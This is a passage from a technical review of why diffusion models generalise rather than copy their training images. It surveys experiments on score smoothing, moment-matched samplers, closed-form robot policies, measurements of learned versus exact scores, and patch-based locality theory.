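Scarvelis and colleagues used two image datasets, with a single smoothing width for each. The first contains 1,000 pictures of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values per picture. They built the sampler from 800 of these and trained a standard diffusion model on the same 800 for comparison. The second is CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each face into 700 numbers (its latent code) and decode them back into a picture, and then ran the sampler on these codes. They compared it with a variational autoencoder (VAE) of the same architecture, which generates faces by decoding random Gaussian codes.

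The experiments measure image quality with two scores. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares generated and real images using features from an image classifier, and lower is better. The inception score is higher when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images.

| | Butterflies: smoothed sampler | Butterflies: trained diffusion model | Faces: smoothed sampler | Faces: VAE |
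|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.108 |
| Inception score | 2.20 | 1.87 | 2.22 | 1.68 |
| Time per sample | 0.41 s, laptop CPU | 1.20 s, GPU | 0.044 s, CPU | negligible |
| Raw samples discarded as copies | about 40% | – | about 66% | – |

The butterfly model took about five hours to train on a GPU, while the smoothed sampler needed no training. But the model is a weak baseline, because 800 pictures and 20,000 training steps are very little for a diffusion model. The face comparison includes no diffusion network.

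The settings also allow little diffusion. The face sampler starts at σ ≈ 0.01 from a randomly chosen training code plus noise of that size, and takes a single step. With M = 2, that step returns the average of two training codes. These are often the same code, so the team had to discard about two-thirds of the samples. Nearly every remaining face must be the decoded midpoint between two training codes. The butterfly sampler takes two steps and works in much the same way.

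The face experiment tests whether midpoints between nearby codes decode to realistic faces. They often do, and some samples have hats or glasses, which the VAE rarely or never produced. This is largely due to the autoencoder, which the team trained with a penalty that encourages the codes to lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The method works on the butterfly images in raw pixels because the images are well aligned.

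Using more perturbed copies made little difference to the scores. Increasing M from 2 to 8 changed the KID for faces from 0.091 to 0.095, which is within the error, but more of the pictures looked like averaged faces. The shape of the perturbations also made little difference, since Gaussian and Gumbel noise of matching size gave almost identical scores.

Yao and Paulin later varied the smoothing width for the same sampler on another set of face codes. The widest smoothing, with h equal to the typical distance between neighbouring codes, produced visible artefacts and unnatural combinations of features. With 32 perturbed copies instead of 2, the faces were much less varied and looked more like an average face.

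### One hundred handwritten fours

*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* compares score smoothing with the kernel density estimate on MNIST handwritten digits, using an autoencoder to compress each image into a code of 32 numbers. Both methods receive a random 100 of the 5,842 codes for the digit 4, and the full set stands in for the true manifold.

It then measured two distances for each generated code, one to the nearest of the 100 training codes and one to the nearest of all 5,842. If a sample has moved along the manifold, the second distance should be smaller than the first, because the sample is now close to a real 4 outside the training set.

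For the kernel density estimate, the two distances were the same at every width. The estimate adds noise in all 32 directions, so even a width of 0.026 places a sample about 0.15 from its training code, and no other real four is closer. With score smoothing at widths from 0.04 to 0.1, some samples were closer to unseen fours than to any training example. The decoded pictures also showed this difference. As the smoothing increased, the score-smoothed samples changed from copies into new, recognisable fours, while the pictures from the kernel density estimate quickly deteriorated.

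The theorem for flat data does not explain this advantage. It guarantees that smoothing has no effect in directions the training examples do not span, but 100 codes can easily span all 32 directions. The advantage must come from the arrangement of the codes. The team found that most of the variation among a code's 50 nearest neighbours lay in fewer than 32 directions, so the fours form something like a lower-dimensional surface. The evidence that samples move along this surface is modest, since only some came closer to unseen fours.

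### Curves of images in pixel space

Score smoothing is harder in pixel space, because training examples are further apart. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* tests it there on image sets that form a single closed curve, so the true manifold is known.

In the first set, each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a round bright spot, and moving along the curve moves the spot around a circle. The training set contained 16 evenly spaced images. For the kernel density estimate, the distance to the curve again grew in step with the distance to the training images. Ordinary score smoothing, which perturbs equally in all directions, did only slightly better.

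The geometry suggests why. Calculated from the formula for the spot, neighbouring training images are about 7 apart in pixel space, while the curve's radius of curvature is about 6. At a training image, smoothing pulls equally towards the neighbours on both sides. The parts of the pull along the curve cancel, leaving a pull towards the inside of the curve. A sample therefore leaves the training image and the curve at the same time. The theorem on curved manifolds does not apply, because it requires perturbations far smaller than the radius of curvature, and the widths ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 in each of the 4,096 pixels.

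The team then tried a smoothing kernel adapted to the manifold. For a noisy point x, it shifts a copy of the true curve to pass through x and averages the score only over points on that copy. The score still comes only from the 16 training images. At the same distance from the training data, samples from this version stayed much closer to the curve. They also filled the gaps between training images and showed rounder spots.

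The adapted kernel also works less well when the curve bends sharply, even though its smoothing follows the true curve. A further test with 32 training images reduced the spot's width from 0.25 to 0.1. As the spot shrank, the distance between neighbouring images stayed at about 4, but the radius of the bend fell from about 7.6 to 3.2 and the samples moved further from the curve.

The second set of experiments used real digits. The team took three images of a 4, connected their codes in a triangle, and decoded points along it into a closed loop of 32 × 32 pixel images. Ten images from the loop served as training data, and the sampler worked directly on pixels. The team measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of classifier features between generated and real images.

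With ordinary smoothing, the FID for images again followed a U-shape, improving at first and then rising steeply because the samples became blurred averages. Smoothing adapted to the loop blurred the samples less and avoided the steep rise. Loops made from the digits 2 and 7 gave similar results. The FID values are rough because each came from 100 samples and 128 features, too few samples to estimate a full covariance matrix. This affects both kinds of smoothing, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either value.

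The experiments show how much the direction of smoothing matters, but because the adapted kernel is built from the true curve, they do not show how a network could find the right directions from the training images.

### Restoring the spread that smoothing removes

Yao and Paulin's correction holds the mean and covariance of a group of samples at their training values and needs no knowledge of the manifold. Their sampler, MM-SOLD, starts from training examples with a little added noise and stays at that noise level throughout. At each step, it moves every point along the smoothed score, adds a small random displacement, and then shifts and rescales the whole group to restore the training mean and covariance. The correction requires more points than dimensions.

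With many points and enough steps, the samples follow the density

$$\rho(x)\;\propto\;p_h(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\lambda^{\top}(x-\mu)-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda(x-\mu)\Big).$$

Here p_h is the smoothed density from the previous section, μ is the mean of the training data, and the vector λ and matrix Λ are chosen to restore the mean and covariance. This distribution is the closest to p_h in Kullback–Leibler divergence among all those with the right mean and covariance. For example, if smoothing has shrunk the variance of a one-dimensional Gaussian from 1 to 1/4, then Λ is 1 − 4 = −3, so the extra factor grows away from the mean and undoes the shrinkage.

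Yao and Paulin measured how much plain smoothing distorts the data by drawing samples directly from p_h for 1,000 images of the digit 8, compressed to 40 numbers each. The covariance of the samples was off by 92%, where 100% would mean that every sample had collapsed to a single point. Only 22% of held-out test images had a generated sample nearby. After they estimated λ and Λ and applied the correction, the covariance error fell to 41%, and 77% of the test images had a sample nearby. On faces, the same correction reduced the covariance error from 88% to 25% and the FID from 65.6 to 21.8.

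The smoothing width for the digits was 0.6 times the typical distance between neighbouring codes. A width like this spreads samples almost evenly along a long row of evenly spaced points, where each point has two neighbours, but a point in 40 dimensions can have dozens at similar distances. At this width, a perturbed copy of a training example has about a 20% chance of moving closer to any one neighbour than to the original. With 20 neighbours in independent directions, the copy has only about a 1% chance of staying closest to its own example. The smoothed denoiser then averages over many examples and returns something near their centre, so the samples collapse.

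MM-SOLD adjusts the group of samples directly, so it doesn't need to estimate Λ, which has hundreds of entries for 40 dimensions and many thousands for faces. It also depends less on the smoothing width than the plain smoothed sampler. In the digit experiments it had a lower KID over most of the widths tested, with the largest gains at wide smoothing, where plain averaging is most harmful.

### Copies can score as well as new samples

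Yao and Paulin compared their sampler with several others on images of the digit 8 and on 27,000 training images from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces. They counted a generated code as a copy if it was closer to a training code than nearly all training codes are to each other.

| Sampler | Digit 8: KID | Digit 8: copies | Faces: FID | Faces: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed score, from nearest neighbours | 0.042 | 100% | 12.3 | 100% |
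| Plain smoothing | 0.047 | 0.1% | 13.3 | 0% |
| MM-SOLD | 0.031 | 0% | 12.4 | 0% |
| Diffusion network trained on the codes | 0.103 | 1.3% | 16.6 | 0% |

On faces, the sampler that copied every code had the best FID, slightly better than MM-SOLD's. FID and KID compare only whole groups of images, so a good score is evidence of generalisation only when combined with a separate check for copies. This also applies to the butterfly results, where the team discarded exact copies but kept midpoints between similar pictures.

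The differences between the samplers are small, and the comparison favours the methods with many settings. For the digits, Yao and Paulin chose the best setting for each score on the same test images they used to report it, and they call the results exploratory. The trained network is again a modest baseline, trained for 13 minutes on the digits and 79 minutes on the faces.

Much of the quality of the face pictures also comes from a trained network. MM-SOLD produces a code for each picture, and a decoder turns the code into the picture and adds the sharp detail. The decoder is itself a diffusion model, trained on another collection of faces.

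A classification test gives evidence that doesn't depend on FID or KID. Yao and Paulin trained a small network to recognise all ten digits from 1,000 codes per digit, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on test images. Adding 9,000 MM-SOLD samples per digit raised accuracy to 97.4%, with the smoothing settings chosen on separate validation data. The new samples therefore carry useful information about the digits. It is unclear how much of the gain depends on their novelty, because Yao and Paulin did not compare them with training codes with simple noise added.

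### Where plain averages are good enough

Some data can be averaged without an autoencoder. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (Mishra and Manchester, 2026) uses the smoothed sampler to control robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. Each output is a short sequence of movement commands. Mishra and Manchester argue that averages of recorded actions are usually reasonable, unlike averages of photographs.

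They compared the sampler on simulated tasks with a policy that replays the action from the closest demonstration, and with published results for trained diffusion policies. The first row of the table gives the share of the target area covered, and the other rows give the success rate.

| Task | Replaying the closest action | Smoothed sampler | Trained diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 63% | 80% | 79% |
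| Fitting a square nut | 14% | 80% | 89% |
| Transport with two arms | 1% | 59% | 84% |
| Moving a can | 2% | 29% | 100% |
| Hanging a tool | 7% | 20% | 87% |

The smoothed sampler beat replay on all five tasks and came close to the trained network on the first two. Using only simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 18 of 25 trials of the block-pushing task on a real robot arm. It did far worse than the network on the can task. Mishra and Manchester suggest this may be because the can's starting position varies more.

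However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing the score over the noisy action. The sampler also smooths over the conditioning input, by giving more weight to demonstrations recorded in situations similar to the robot's current one.

Smoothing was enough to produce new samples in all of these settings, but their quality depended on what the sampler averaged. Robot commands and well-aligned butterflies could be averaged directly, while faces needed an autoencoder and the image curves needed a kernel that followed the true curve. A network that generates sharp new photographs directly in pixel space must therefore do more than smooth the score equally in all directions.

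## Measurements on trained networks

When a diffusion model's training set is small enough, researchers can compute the exact score and compare it with the learned score. These comparisons show that the learned score is smoother than the exact score in the gaps between training examples. Networks fit the exact score much better close to the examples, although image networks still have measurable errors there.

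### Small networks on simple shapes

Chen trained networks of the kind his theorems describe and plotted the scores they learned. With the training points −1 and +1 and σ ≈ 0.22, networks with 1,024 hidden units learned scores that looked almost exactly like his ramps, though he picked the matching ramps by hand. Stronger weight decay gave wider ramps. With six unevenly spaced points, it also produced smoother scores.

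He then ran the sampler on four evenly spaced points along a line in the plane. He started from 20,000 noisy copies of these points at σ ≈ 0.14 and denoised them separately with the exact score, a ramp with κ = 1.2, and a network trained with weight decay. The spread off the line shrank at about the same rate in all three cases. Along the line, the exact score gathered the samples onto the four points, while the ramp and the network left some between the points. The network's samples looked much more like the ramp's than like the exact score's.

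Chen plots these distributions on a logarithmic scale, which makes a thin spread of samples look substantial. By his formulas, a ramp with κ = 1.2 puts only about 17% of the samples between the four points. He doesn't give the corresponding figure for the network.

Smoothing also appeared without weight decay. Chen trained networks on 4, 8 and 16 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The learned scores were smoother than the exact ones, especially around the circle, and the samples filled nearly straight lines between neighbouring points. The networks therefore produced averages of neighbours and did not find the circle. With 4 points, the middle of each side of the resulting polygon is 0.29 inside the circle, and the polygon gets closer to the circle as points are added. Chen attributes the smoothing to gradient-based training, which theorists have linked to the same curvature penalty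 in networks with one hidden layer.

Chen's last experiments used pieces of a sphere placed in spaces of up to 20 dimensions. The training sets had 36 points on a grid or 64 random points, and the networks had two or three layers and no weight decay. Samples again landed between the training points along the curved surface. Chen shows this by flattening the sphere onto a plane and plotting the samples, but he does not measure their distance from the surface. The task is also easier than its 20 dimensions suggest, because the sphere spans only three of them and the exact score is linear in the other 17.

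### How far image networks are from the exact score

Image networks are too large for plots like these, but one can measure the angle between the learned and the exact score. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) measured it in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* for a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images with added noise. At low noise, the exact score at a noised image points straight back to the original image, so the angle shows how far the network's direction is from the direction of that image.

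They repeated the measurement on a network that copies its training pictures. Its training set had 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. Both networks went through their training sets about 2,000 to 2,600 times.

| Training set | Noise level σ | Average cosine | Angle | Smallest possible error, as a share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.738 | 43° | 45% |
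| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.904 | 25° | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.927 | 22° | 14% |
| Cats and caracals | 0.01 | 0.994 | 6° | 1% |

The last column follows from the angle. If a network's output is at an angle θ to the exact score, its squared error is at least sin²θ times the exact score's squared length, whatever the length of the output. On Chen's scale, the CIFAR-10 network has a loss of roughly 430 to 1,400, while his theorem assumes a loss below 0.015. Even the copying network has a loss of about 140. The theorem limits the total error over all directions, and in an image of 12,288 numbers, small errors in many directions can add up to a large total without preventing a copy.

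Zhou and colleagues take the angles as evidence that the network averages over several nearby training images. But a network that had learned the true score would also show an angle, because some of the added noise looks just like real variation between images, and no denoiser can remove that part without knowing the original image. The fainter the noise, the more of it resembles fine image detail, which would explain why the angle is largest at σ = 0.01. The angle alone does not show whether the errors point towards other training images, as they would if the network were averaging, or along the added noise, as they would if it had learned the true score.

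A second test measures smoothness directly. For each of 10,000 pairs of images from the cat dataset, Zhou and colleagues placed two points 0.2σ apart, one on each side of the boundary where the nearest training image changes. They moved both points one sampling step and compared the distance between them before and after. The exact score moves the points towards different images, so they end up much farther apart. With the step size used, the growth factor at low noise is about half the distance between the two images divided by σ, which can easily exceed 100.

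On the cat dataset, the trained network gave a much smaller factor at low noise. Its score was only 6° from the exact score near the training images, and many of its samples were copies of those images. So a network can fit the exact score closely near the training images, smooth it strongly between them, and still copy them.

### Smoothing as a raised temperature

Zhou and colleagues describe what networks learn as the exact score with a higher softmax temperature. The temperature T divides the exponents before the softmax turns them into weights:

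$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2T}\right).$$

A temperature of T = 1 gives the exact weights, and a larger T spreads the weight over more training images. In the growth test, the trained networks behaved much like the exact score with T above 1.

The temperatures involved are very high. In a separate calculation with 200 CIFAR-10 images and no network, Zhou and colleagues found that the exact score multiplied the distance between nearby points by 28 per small step at T = 1. This factor fell below 1 only at a temperature between 700 and 800.

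In the two-point example, raising the temperature to T changes the denoiser to tanh(x/(σ²T)). Setting T = 1/σ² keeps its slope at 1 midway between the points, close to the slope of Chen's ramp. But at the training point x = 1 the denoiser returns tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, while the ramp returns 1. A temperature that rises this fast blurs the training examples as well as the gaps between them. When Zhou and colleagues trained with temperatures proportional to 1/σ², the images were too smooth, and they settled on temperatures proportional to 1/σ.

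They tested two ways of adding smoothness to a trained network. The first is to omit the noise level from the network's inputs, so that it has to learn one score for all noise levels, as in the experiment by Farghly and colleagues. In the exact version of this combined score, the weight of a training image falls as a power of its distance from x, and the weights at a given x do not become more concentrated as sampling proceeds. Deterministic samplers could fail badly with these networks because their fixed schedule was set for more noise than the sample still contained, which made them overshoot. Samplers that add fresh noise worked.

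The second method changes the training target at low noise. The network learns a score computed from the K training images nearest to the original image, weighted by a softmax with a raised temperature. Zhou and colleagues found these neighbours by comparing either pixels or features from an image classifier.

| Model | Cats: copies in 1,000 samples | CIFAR-10: copies in 100,000 samples | The same, without three repeated images | CIFAR-10 FID (neighbours by pixels / by features) |
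|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 128 | 514 | 324 | 6.49 |
| No noise level as input | 92 | 447 | 264 | 7.33 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 10 | – | 530 | 238 | – |
| T = 1/σ, K = 30 | 11 | 426 | 172 | 8.32 / 8.08 |
| T = 1/σ, K = 100 | 4 | – | – | 8.67 / 7.97 |
| T = 7/σ, K = 10 | 4 | – | – | – |
| T = 7/σ, K = 100 | – | – | – | 50.81 / 7.96 |

A generated cat picture counts as a copy if its nearest training image is less than two-thirds as far away as the second nearest. This test could not separate the models on CIFAR-10, so Zhou and colleagues filtered the samples by pixel and feature distance and checked the remaining pairs of samples and training images by eye.

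Raising the temperature cut copying by over 90% on the cat dataset and, excluding three often-repeated car pictures, by roughly half on CIFAR-10. The total count of copies on CIFAR-10 went up with K = 10 because of these repeated pictures. At least two of them occur more than 50 times in the training set, so the ten nearest neighbours of such a picture are all the same picture, and averaging them returns a copy. Zhou and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training.

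Image quality fell slightly in most settings, but it fell sharply when the smoothing was strong and neighbours were chosen by comparing pixels. On the CelebA faces, going from 30 to 100 such neighbours at T = 5/σ raised the FID from 9.6 to 36.6 and made the images look more like an average face. With neighbours chosen by features, the FID stayed at 9.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that images vary along a less curved surface in feature space, so averaging there does less damage.

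These interventions show that smoother targets reduce copying in trained networks, as the experiments without networks had shown for samplers. Zhou and colleagues leave open why an ordinary network would arrive at a smoothed score, and why it would group images by their features.

### Networks fit the exact score only where they train

Training evaluates the network at training images plus noise, but a sampler mostly visits other points. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, measured the learned score at both kinds of points. They used transformer networks of four sizes and ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, each compressed to 4,096 numbers.

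In 4096 dimensions, the noisy versions of a training image lie on a thin shell around it, because the length of the noise is close to σ√4096 = 64σ and varies by only about 0.7σ. Until the noise level reaches about 4, the shells around different images hardly overlap, so the exact score anywhere on a shell points back to that shell's image, as Bertrand and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 at about the same noise level.

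Song and colleagues followed sampling paths of their largest network and divided each point's distance from the training images by 64σ. The ratio was close to 1 only at the very start. It rose after a few steps, so the sampler was further from every training image than a noised training image could be.

A sampler that ends on a new image must leave the shells. If the new image is a distance D from the nearest training image, the sampler's distance from that training image is about √(D² + 64²σ²), which exceeds the shell radius 64σ by more as σ falls. The measurement shows that the sampler leaves the shells early, when the picture is still mostly noise.

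Song and colleagues then measured the squared difference between the learned and the exact velocity, both on noised training images and along the sampling paths. As the models got larger and better, the difference shrank on the noised training images and grew along the sampling paths. They call this selective underfitting.

In another test, they added noise to 200 training images and had the largest network remove it. For noise levels below about 4, the output was consistently closer to the original than to any other training image. They conclude that the network has learned the exact score almost perfectly near its training data. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it used only training images, and a network that had learned the true distribution would also return something close to the original when the noise is light. Repeating the test with unseen photographs would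 show how much of the effect is due to memorisation.

Zhou and colleagues' angles of 22° to 43° also suggest an imperfect fit at low noise, though for a different network and dataset. The two results are compatible because a sampler can return to a training image and still leave some faint noise.

Classifier-free guidance is a further sign that the two regions differ. This common technique strengthens a label's effect by exaggerating the difference between the network's outputs with and without the label. On noised training images, the exact scores with and without the label are almost identical at most noise levels, because the nearest image determines both. Along the sampling paths, the two learned scores differ clearly, and guidance depends on that difference.

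### Training on more of the space brings back copying

Song and colleagues also varied the network's training inputs while keeping its target fixed as the exact score of 100,000 chosen ImageNet images. In the ordinary setting, the network trained only on noisy versions of these images. In the other settings, it also trained on noisy versions of more ImageNet images, up to the whole dataset, but following the target score still led to one of the chosen 100,000.

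The network trained in the ordinary way generated new images. As the training region grew, more of the samples were copies of the 100,000 pictures. This happened with both a transformer and a U-Net, an older design based on convolutions.

The networks could therefore follow the exact score over a much larger part of the space than they usually do, so a lack of capacity does not fully explain their smoothness between training images. Ordinary training places almost no points between those images, so the network's output there depends on its own biases. Song and colleagues do not identify those biases.

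The results are evidence against the simplest account of smoothing, in which a network averages the exact score over the same width everywhere. A width large enough to fill the gaps in high dimensions would also change the score near the training images, where bigger networks fit it better. Chen's ramp and the denoisers that Zeno and colleagues studied have the right shape, since they are exact around each training point and depart from the exact score in between.

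In Chen's account, most samples end up on training points because he starts the ramp from noised copies of the training data. The high dimension also helps with this difficulty, since a sampler that has already left the shells at high noise does not have this limit.

Some error on the noised training images is still necessary, and Pidstrigach's argument for samplers that add random noise gives a minimum. Let L(σ) be the loss on Chen's scale. The divergence between the outputs of the exact and the learned sampler is at most

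$$\int L(\sigma)\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

For 90% of the outputs to be new, a standard inequality requires this integral to be at least about 1.7. A loss of 1.7 over a 2.7-fold range of noise levels would reach it. That loss is over 100 times the ceiling in Chen's theorem, but for ImageNet images represented by 4,096 numbers, it is only 0.04% of the loss of a network that removes no noise. A network can therefore look almost exact on its training points and still produce mostly new images. Such a network cannot be exact there at every noise level, so "no underfitting" near the training data can only be approximately true.

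### Separately trained networks agree

An earlier result suggested that learned scores depend on more than a network's own training images. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained networks on non-overlapping sets of images. With enough images, the networks learned nearly the same distribution.

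Averaging over a few neighbours would not obviously produce this agreement, because two networks that each blended their own nearest training images would be blending different images. Their outputs should differ unless the two training sets were very dense. The networks must share some bias about how images vary, in addition to smoothness.

Song and colleagues' later work suggests how such agreement can coexist with a close fit to the training set. They drew 100 points from a Gaussian in 20 dimensions, whose true score is a simple linear function, and trained a ten-layer network on them. The learned score approached the exact score of the 100 points when measured on noised training points, but approached the true score when measured over the whole distribution. Two networks trained this way on different points would disagree near their own training points and agree elsewhere, where most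 of the sampling happens. The true score is unusually easy to learn in this case, and nobody can compute it for photographs.

### Smooth scores can also produce false samples

Filling a gap between training examples is useful only if real data could lie there. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, traced some false samples to smoothness. When the data form separate groups, or modes, the true score changes abruptly between them. A network learns a more gradual change, so some samples end up in the empty space between two modes.

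Chen's ramp, published later, behaves the same way. Its formula treats gaps between two examples of one kind and gaps between two different kinds alike, so a smoothness bias alone produces new samples and false ones by the same mechanism.

Which gaps between training points the network fills depends on how it represents distance. Song and colleagues placed four training points on a line at −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, and defined points on the same side of zero as similar. An ordinary network generated samples between −0.2 and 0.2, which are close together but on opposite sides of zero. When they gave the network polar coordinates, in which points on the same side share a direction, it generated samples between the two points on each side instead. Building this similarity into the network's design had a similar effect.

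Something similar seems to help large image models. Adding a training term that aligns a network's internal features with those of an existing image encoder lowers FID considerably. Song and colleagues found that this term barely changed the learned score on noised training images but changed it much more along sampling paths.

### Faces between two extremes

Gaps in a training set can also be much larger than the distance between neighbouring pictures. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) tested whether a diffusion model could generate faint smiles after training on 60,000 CelebA faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not. They removed the faint smiles from the training set with a group of classifiers that had to agree on each picture.

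On its own, the model rarely generated faces between the two extremes in its training set. A separate classifier rated the smiles in 10,000 samples, and the ratings clustered at the two ends much as they did in the training set. With dark-haired and blond faces, only 28 of 10,000 samples fell in the middle range. Most of these had brown hair, and most of the others resulted from unusual lighting.

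Deschenaux and colleagues obtained many faces with faint smiles when they steered the sampler with a classifier that had also seen only the extremes. They pushed each sample towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time, with a strength of 30 for each. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ratings and an even spread from 3.5 to 0.6. A strength of 75 reduced it to 0.2, but the pictures had more visible flaws.

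Steering multiplies the density by (q(1 − q))³⁰, where q is the classifier's probability that a face is smiling. An ambiguous face with q = 0.5 therefore gains a factor of about 10²¹ over one with q = 0.95. The experiment shows that the learned score can turn noise into a convincing faint smile when the sampler is forced into the gap, but not that the model's own smoothness would lead it there.

Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some faint smiles and left them in the training data. Deschenaux and colleagues tested this with artificial images in which a small white circle was always near the left or right edge. With the same steering, 78% of the samples had a circle in the middle region, where no training image had one. About 4% had no circle or two circles.

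The smoothness of the classifier mattered here too. When the classifier's probability changed gradually across the empty middle, over 90% of the samples landed there. A technique that limits how steep a network can be produced such a classifier in some runs, but the average over ten runs was no better than without it.

The evidence on extrapolation, meaning the generation of attributes beyond the range of the training data, is weaker. Deschenaux and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which a classifier trained on artificial data steered the model to generate faces with green lips, which the model had never seen. They explain that extrapolation is difficult because a classifier trained on two extremes learns the simplest rule that separates them and gives little guidance beyond them. Even interpolation sometimes failed; for example, the models struggled to generate intermediate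 rotations of three-dimensional objects.

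## Experiments that test other explanations

A bias towards smooth functions may not be the only reason trained networks depart from the exact score between their training images. Researchers have proposed three sources of new samples: an image network may compute each pixel mainly from its surroundings, its training targets are noisy, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of these turn out to cause smoothness, so they are not alternatives to it.

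### A denoiser that sees only patches

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each output pixel therefore depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli derived the denoiser with the lowest training loss under both restrictions.

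Such a network has to give the same output wherever it meets the same noisy patch, so one can minimise the loss separately for each possible patch. The best output for pixel p is the average of all the clean pixels that could have been at the patch's centre:

$$D(x;\sigma)_p=\sum_q w_q\,c(q),\qquad w_q\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-q\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here x_p is the noisy patch around p, q runs over every patch of every training image, and c(q) is the centre pixel of q. This is the exact denoiser with patches in place of whole images.

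Equivariance alone adds little, because the sampler can produce only shifted copies of the training images. Locality alone lets distant parts of an image come from different training images, but each patch has to stay in its original position. With both constraints, any training patch can appear anywhere in the image. Real networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, so their output near an edge can depend on the distance to it. Kamb and Ganguli therefore restrict pixels near an edge to training patches at a matching distance from the edge.

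They also proved that if the sampler converges as the noise goes to zero, each pixel in a finished sample equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the output patch around it. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

### Why mosaics lie outside the convex hull

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A patch is closer to the black training patch if most of its nine pixels are black. A finished sample can therefore be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. In a 32 by 32 pixel image whose edges wrap around, vertical stripes at least two pixels wide alone give about 4.9 million such patterns.

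The two training images are all black and all white, so their convex hull contains only uniform greys. With black as 0 and white as 1, the training images are 32 apart, and a picture that is black on the left and white on the right is 16 from the nearest grey. Similarly, if two photographs differ equally in both halves, joining the left half of one to the right half of the other gives a picture whose distance from any weighted average of the photographs is at least half the distance between them.

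In the black-and-white example, smoothing the score over whole images would give only copies of the training images or greys. Using patches also eases the shortage of data, because a training set covers the possible small patches far more densely than the possible images. The number of mosaics that patches can form grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

### Predicting individual pictures

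Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with two kinds of convolutional network, which they trained without weight decay. Each output pixel can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels in the smaller network, a ResNet, and on the whole image in the other, a U-Net. For each noise level, they chose the patch size that best matched the network on separate sampling runs. They found that the networks relied on large patches at high noise and on patches of only 3 by 3 pixels at the end of sampling.

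They then started the formula and the network from the same noise and compared the final images pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² over 100 samples, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data and network | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Exact denoiser (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Clothing, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
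| Clothing, U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Faces, ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Faces, U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The copies score as high as 0.80 on clothing, probably because pictures of clothing share a layout, so the gap between columns is more informative than any single value. The gap is largest on CIFAR-10. The U-Net for faces matches better when patches keep their position, because eyes and mouths are always in similar places and this network uses enough of the image to determine where each pixel is.

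The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. On images of clothing, both the formula and the networks produce trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg without any information about how many legs the trousers already have.

Most large image models contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture and so violate the assumption of locality. The last row shows that the formula still predicts much of the output of a network with these layers. In the largest group of samples, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Locality therefore explains the results for purely convolutional networks much better than those for commonly used designs.

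Locality is one cause of smoothness. A denoiser restricted to local patches is smoother than the exact denoiser, even though its formula includes no smoothing. For two examples a distance L apart, the denoiser's slope midway between them is L²/(4σ²). Two CIFAR-10 images whose values typically differ by 0.7 are about 39 apart, so the slope is about 23 at σ = 4. Their 15 by 15 patches are only about 18 apart, so a denoiser restricted to such patches has a slope of about 5.

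Smoothness may also help determine the locality. Kamb and Ganguli cannot predict the patch sizes in advance, but they suggest that a network uses the largest patch for which it can represent the score efficiently, without separating too many individual examples. If so, a limit on the complexity of the function the network learns would set the patch size.

### Locality without convolutions

Networks that could use the whole image also turn out to be local. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) compared four CIFAR-10 networks, two U-Nets and two transformers, with the exact denoiser on noised training images. All four were close to the exact denoiser at low and high noise. Between σ = 0.3 and σ = 10 they made large errors, which peaked near σ = 3 and were similar across the four networks.

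They then measured how strongly each output pixel of one U-Net responds to each input pixel. Half of the total response came from a 3 by 3 pixel patch at σ = 0.03 and a 13 by 13 pixel patch at σ = 30. The other designs showed the same trend.

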